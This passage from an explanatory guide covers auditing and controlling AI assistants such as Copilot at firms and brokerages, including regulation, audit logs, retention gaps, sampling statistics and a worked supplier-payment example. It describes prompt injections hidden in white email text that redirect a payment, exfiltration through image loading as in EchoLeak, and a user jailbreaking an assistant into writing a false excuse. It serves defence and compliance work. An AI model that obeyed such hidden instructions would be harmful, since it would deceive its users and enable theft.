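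FINRA published its next report on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026) writes in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that 25% of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. The new report focuses more on agents, which carry out several steps with little human involvement. FINRA warns that agents can stray beyond their intended task and compound hallucinated errors. It suggests giving them narrow access, keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, logging their activity in detail, and deciding who has authority to shut them down.

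Restricting an agent's access is a more concrete measure than the advice on reviewing text, and probably more effective. An agent with no access to the payment system can't pay a thief, however persuasive the thief's email is.

### Changes under discussion

FINRA wants to relax the requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. It published the proposal on July 9, 2026, and invited comments until September 11 (FINRA, 2026). *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210* (Connors, Leon and colleagues, 2026) explains that each firm would write procedures suited to its size and business to determine which retail communications still need that approval.

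One reason for the proposal is that firms are producing more messages, partly with AI. A principal who has to approve hundreds of routine items may read all of them less carefully. But of these reviews, only approval in advance can stop a misleading summary before customers see it. Whether the change would help investors depends on whether firms can tell in advance which messages are risky. That is harder with AI text, because a false figure can appear in an otherwise routine update.

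ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's agenda listed two recordkeeping proposals for October, including one to clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that the agency's examination priorities, published in October, emphasize fee conflicts, complex products and cyber risks.

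The industry has asked for a narrower duty. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, argues that AI-generated meeting transcripts aren't communications and that the rules should exclude them. The law firm Gibson Dunn describes a proposal that would go further and exclude AI-generated meeting summaries, as well as all prompts people give AI tools and the responses they receive.

This argument has some merit. Firms never had to record a broker's private thoughts while drafting a letter, and a firm that stores every prompt keeps a lot of trivia. But a meeting summary may be the only surviving account of what a broker told a customer. If Dana's email misstated a risk, the prompt and the first draft would show whether she or the assistant made the mistake. Under the broader exclusion, her firm could delete both and keep only the email.

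Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. These requirements apply to the system, not to each message it produces. A tool that screens job applicants would usually count as high-risk, while an assistant that summarizes a supplier's emails generally would not. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for uses such as recruitment, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone it to December 2, 2027.

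### What Copilot records

Unlike a brokerage, a manufacturer like Priya's employer has no duty to supervise correspondence, but it would want the same records if someone found a false summary of the Halden thread. Microsoft stores these records in several places. The table shows where an investigator would look in Microsoft Purview, the company's set of compliance tools.

| Question | Where to look | Limitation |
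| --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked for the summary, when, and in which app? | Audit log | Kept for 180 days by default |
| Which emails and files did Copilot open? | Audit log | Names each item, without the passages used |
| Which model wrote the summary? | Audit log, which has fields for name, version and provider | Doesn't show whether the model was accurate |
| Did Microsoft's software detect an injection or a jailbreak? | Audit log, with a flag for each item opened and each prompt | Can be wrong in either direction |
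| What did the user type, and what did Copilot answer? | A hidden folder in the user's mailbox | Depends on the retention policy |
| What did a file say at the time? | A saved copy of that version | Only if the employer has set this up |

Microsoft automatically creates audit records for any organization that has auditing switched on. The XPIADetected field (XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack") is attached to the email or file in which the software detected an injection, while the jailbreak flag is attached to the user's prompt. An investigator can therefore see whether the software suspected Ivo's email or something Priya typed.

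Microsoft's audit logs "do not store full prompt and response text", according to a statement that TechInformed quotes in its report on a playbook Microsoft published for investigators in June 2026. Microsoft (2026) calls this design "metadata-first". A Microsoft overview is easy to misread on this point because it says that "prompts and responses are captured in the unified audit log". An investigator can learn from the log that Copilot opened Ivo's email, but must search the mailbox to read the false summary and examine the email itself to find the white text.

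The playbook treats a jailbreak flag as a possible sign of an attack that an investigator still has to confirm, TechInformed reports. The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence, because Microsoft's classifier missed the injections in EchoLeak and ReLeak, and a missed attack presumably leaves the flag at "false".

The playbook also suggests looking into anyone with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour. The threshold is sensible for spotting bulk copying, since staff in the British business department's trial averaged only 72 actions over three months. But a theft like EchoLeak needs only one ordinary question, so a count of events would not reveal it.

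### How long the text survives

Copilot copies prompts and responses into a hidden mailbox folder, and the employer's retention policy determines how long they stay there. In Microsoft's example, the policy keeps messages for 30 days and then deletes them. If a user deletes a chat after 10 days, investigators can still search it until the 30 days are over, and usually for a few days longer.

Under a policy that only deletes, a chat the user deletes can be permanently lost in little more than a week, unless a legal hold or another policy protects it. Suppose Priya got her false excuse about the bank's transfer system and then deleted the conversation. The audit log should still show that she had used Copilot, perhaps with a jailbreak flag, but nobody could read what she had asked for, and the email to Halden would look as though she had written it without help.

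Many employers may have a gap in their retention policies without knowing it. Microsoft used to cover Copilot and Teams chats with the same retention setting but has since separated them. The new location for Copilot "isn't included in existing policies", according to Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*, so an administrator has to select it. A brokerage with an older policy should check that it covers Copilot.

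A brokerage also can't rely on the audit log as its official archive. Microsoft's training material says the log keeps records for 180 days by default, far short of the required three years. Microsoft sells an extension to ten years, but *Control 1.7*, from the same unofficial guide, warns that this doesn't make the log the kind of record store Rule 17a-4 requires. Firms have traditionally met that requirement with storage that nobody can alter or erase, and since 2022 the SEC has also allowed systems that keep a complete history of changes.

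Staff who use an unapproved tool may leave no such trail. Microsoft can retain exchanges with ChatGPT or Gemini, but only if the employer has set up a policy to capture them. A total ban on AI may therefore leave an employer with less evidence than an approved assistant would. Debevoise recommends training staff and giving them approved tools to reduce unsupervised use.

Keeping every record also carries legal risk. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), a post on the specialist site Office365ITPros, relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if the records show Copilot opened certain files for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if the employee never looked at them.

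### Records and restrictions that failed

In August 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of Pistachio, disclosed that Copilot could use a file's contents without the audit log naming the file. Exploiting the flaw took no sophisticated attack, and Korman had found it by chance. An employee planning to leave with confidential designs could have read them through Copilot without the log showing which files were used. Microsoft fixed the flaw but said it would not tell customers, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*, so Korman published it himself.

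Office365ITPros tested the corrected version and found that the log listed the files Copilot had used, but the fix can't restore entries that Copilot never wrote. An employer with logs from before August 2025 therefore can't treat a missing file name as proof that nobody opened the file. Without Korman, the employer would have had no reason to doubt those logs.

Some gaps in audit logs are known limitations. According to an undated Microsoft guide, auditing doesn't cover Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off, though Microsoft may have changed this since. If it hasn't, a meeting like Marta's could leave no transcript to check the summary against and no log entry showing that Copilot wrote the summary.

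Employers can label emails and files as confidential and bar Copilot from processing them. For at least several weeks in early 2026, Copilot Chat processed labeled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite this restriction. Customers reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

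Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Microsoft maintained no unauthorized access had occurred. This is plausible, because people could already open their own drafts and sent messages. But the ban on Copilot processing confidential emails is also meant to keep confidential text out of summaries that people then forward, and out of a context that may contain an attacker's email.

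The site's author was surprised that Microsoft's testing had missed this, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items. Any employer can run the test he used. He sent a message labeled confidential about an invented project, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. Repeating this weekly, with a labeled message in each folder, takes a few minutes and would have revealed the fault.

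### How many items to sample

Reviewing a random sample is the cheapest way to find out how often an assistant's summaries are wrong. Let p be the share of faulty items, s the reviewers' recall and n the number of items they read. A reviewer finds an error in any one item with probability ps, so the chance of finding at least one error in the whole sample is

1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If 1% of summaries are faulty and reviewers catch every faulty one they read, they must read 299 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they catch only half, they must read 598. The last column of the table assumes a recall of one third, roughly that of the doctors in Biro's study.

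| Share of items that are faulty | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch a third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 179 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 898 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 8,986 |

By the same formula, if reviewers who catch every error find none in a sample of 299 summaries, the employer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its summaries are faulty. If the reviewers catch only half the errors, the limit rises to about 2%. An employer that hasn't measured how many errors its reviewers catch, for instance by planting some, doesn't know which limit applies.

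Estimating the error rate takes more work than finding one error. Suppose reviewers who catch half of all errors read 598 summaries and find six with errors. The best estimate is that 2% of summaries are faulty (6 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 598), but the true rate could easily be from about 0.7% to 4.4%. A manager who saw four errors one quarter and eight the next would have little reason to conclude that the assistant had got worse.

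These figures assume that the sample is random and makes up a small part of the total. An office with only 1,000 summaries, 10 of them faulty, would need to read 258 instead of 299. The riskiest items may also be scarce, which is a bigger practical problem. If an office writes 10,000 summaries a month and 200 of them concern payments, a random sample of 299 will contain about six payment summaries. Sampling the payment summaries separately, or checking all 200, would be better.

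Random sampling is nearly useless for finding injections. If 100 emails in a million contain an injection, even perfect reviewers would have to read about 30,000 emails to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a minute each, that would take 500 hours.

Sampling messages after they have gone out also doesn't stop people from reading the faulty ones. If 1% of the 10,000 summaries in a month are faulty, a sample of 299 will contain about three of the 100 faulty summaries. Someone can send corrections for those three, if it isn't too late, but the other 97 will remain uncorrected. The sample prevents errors only if the employer changes something because of it. If the reviewers found that summaries kept omitting objections, for example, the employer could add a heading for disagreements to its template and take another sample to see whether that had helped.

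Reviewing the same 299 summaries before they went out would prevent three errors rather than correct them afterwards, but the other 97 would remain. Human review can prevent most errors only if an employer's reviewers check most items before they go out and catch most of the errors in them.

### The Halden payment, control by control

This table sets six possible controls against the four faulty texts from the Halden example.

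| Control | Prompt injection: false date and bank account | Jailbreak: false excuse to Halden | Hallucination: late fee waived | Inaccurate summary: objection missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit what the assistant can read or send | Works if outside email is off limits | Prevents automatic sending, but Priya can paste the text | No effect | Can cause more omissions |
| Strip hidden text | Works against white text | No effect | No effect | No effect |
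| Automatic checks | May flag Ivo's email | May flag Priya's prompts | Fair chance of catching it | Small chance |
| Author compares the text with its source | Can catch both | No effect, because Priya knows it is false | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Confirm payment details by phone | Stops the theft | No effect | Catches it only by luck | No effect |
| Sample after sending | Too late for the money | May reveal it | Measures how often it happens | Measures how often it happens |

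Blocking email from outside the company would keep out the invoice along with the thief's instructions, so the summary would lack the amount and the original date. A narrower limit is to summarize Marta's decision from the meeting transcript alone, since Ivo wasn't at the meeting and nothing he wrote could have changed what she said. Keeping confidential contracts out of the context would also protect them from theft if the ban worked, but it did not work reliably in January 2026.

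Taking away the assistant's ability to send email and make payments is less disruptive, since Priya loses only a few seconds by pressing "send" herself. Data can still leave when an app loads an image, as in EchoLeak, so this limit has to cover the app's own connections as well as the assistant's tools.

**Hidden text.** Before the assistant reads an email, software can remove any text that a person would not see on the screen. The software can then remove the thief's white sentences without judging whether they are an attack. It must compare the color of the text with its background, or it will also delete white headings on a dark banner. The thief could respond by writing the new account number in plain black text. Priya might then notice it, but she might also believe it, because the email really came from Ivo's mailbox.

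**Automatic checks.** An injection detector may flag Ivo's email, and a faithfulness checker has a fair chance of catching the invented waiver. The checker should also catch the false payment date if the employer gives it only the transcript as the source, because the transcript shows that Marta moved the date. If the source is everything in the context, the checker may miss the error, because the hidden sentence that reports the payment as confirmed supports the summary.

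**The author's check.** Priya was at the meeting, so she is well placed to notice a wrong date or a missing objection. If she opened the email cited for the bank account, she would also notice that she could not see the account there, because it is in white text.

Priya's check can't protect against her own jailbreak. Someone else who knows the real reason for the delay has to read the email before it goes to Halden. Rule 3110 requires this separation at brokerages by barring supervisors from reviewing their own work. Marta could review the emails at Priya's company, but she probably won't want to read every one sent to a supplier. The company could instead search the stored prompts. A Microsoft tool looks for misconduct in prompts and responses, and it replaces users' names with pseudonyms so that reviewers don't initially know who wrote the messages.

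Before changing the account, a clerk calls Halden on a number from the signed contract and asks whether the new details are correct. A number from the email or the summary isn't safe, because the thief could have supplied it. An incoming call from "Ivo" isn't enough either, because criminals can imitate voices with AI. FINRA's 2027 report lists such deepfake scams among the risks to brokerages. This control works whether the thief deceived the assistant, Priya or both.

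Brokerages already have a duty of this kind. FINRA Rule 3110 requires a documented way to confirm with customers, notify them or follow up when money moves from their accounts to someone else's. It lets firms use reasonable, risk-based criteria to decide whether an instruction to move money is authentic. FINRA wrote that requirement to guard against people who impersonate customers, but it needs no amendment to cover an email that deceives an AI assistant.

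**Sampling.** A reviewer who reads the false summary a month later will find that the €48,000 is gone. In the other three cases, a late discovery could still help, because someone could correct the minutes, ask Halden about the late fee, or apologize for the excuse.

### How much review is worth paying for

A check is worthwhile if the average loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the time it takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking a summary takes five minutes of an employee's time at €40 an hour, or €3.33. If 5% of summaries contain an error that matters and the check catches half of these, it prevents one error in every 40 summaries, at a cost of €133 per error. An error in a summary that someone reads to catch up on a project will rarely cause that much damage, so the reader can do without the check. Meeting minutes that a whole department will work from may well justify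 it.

The phone call to Halden takes ten minutes, which costs €6.67. If it stops 90% of attempted thefts of €48,000, it pays for itself as long as more than about one change of bank details in 6,500 is fraudulent. If waiting for the supplier to call back costs the company another €50, the break-even point becomes about one in 760. Companies don't know their fraud rate that precisely, but few change a supplier's bank details often, so even an overcautious rule costs little in total.

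The expected loss from an omission is hard to estimate. If the minutes leave out Tomas's warning, probably nothing will happen. But if Halden does stop the April delivery, production may halt with nobody prepared. A full comparison with the transcript might take half an hour. It is much quicker to send the draft minutes to everyone who spoke and ask whether their point is there. Tomas needs about a minute to check, and he knows which sentence to look for.
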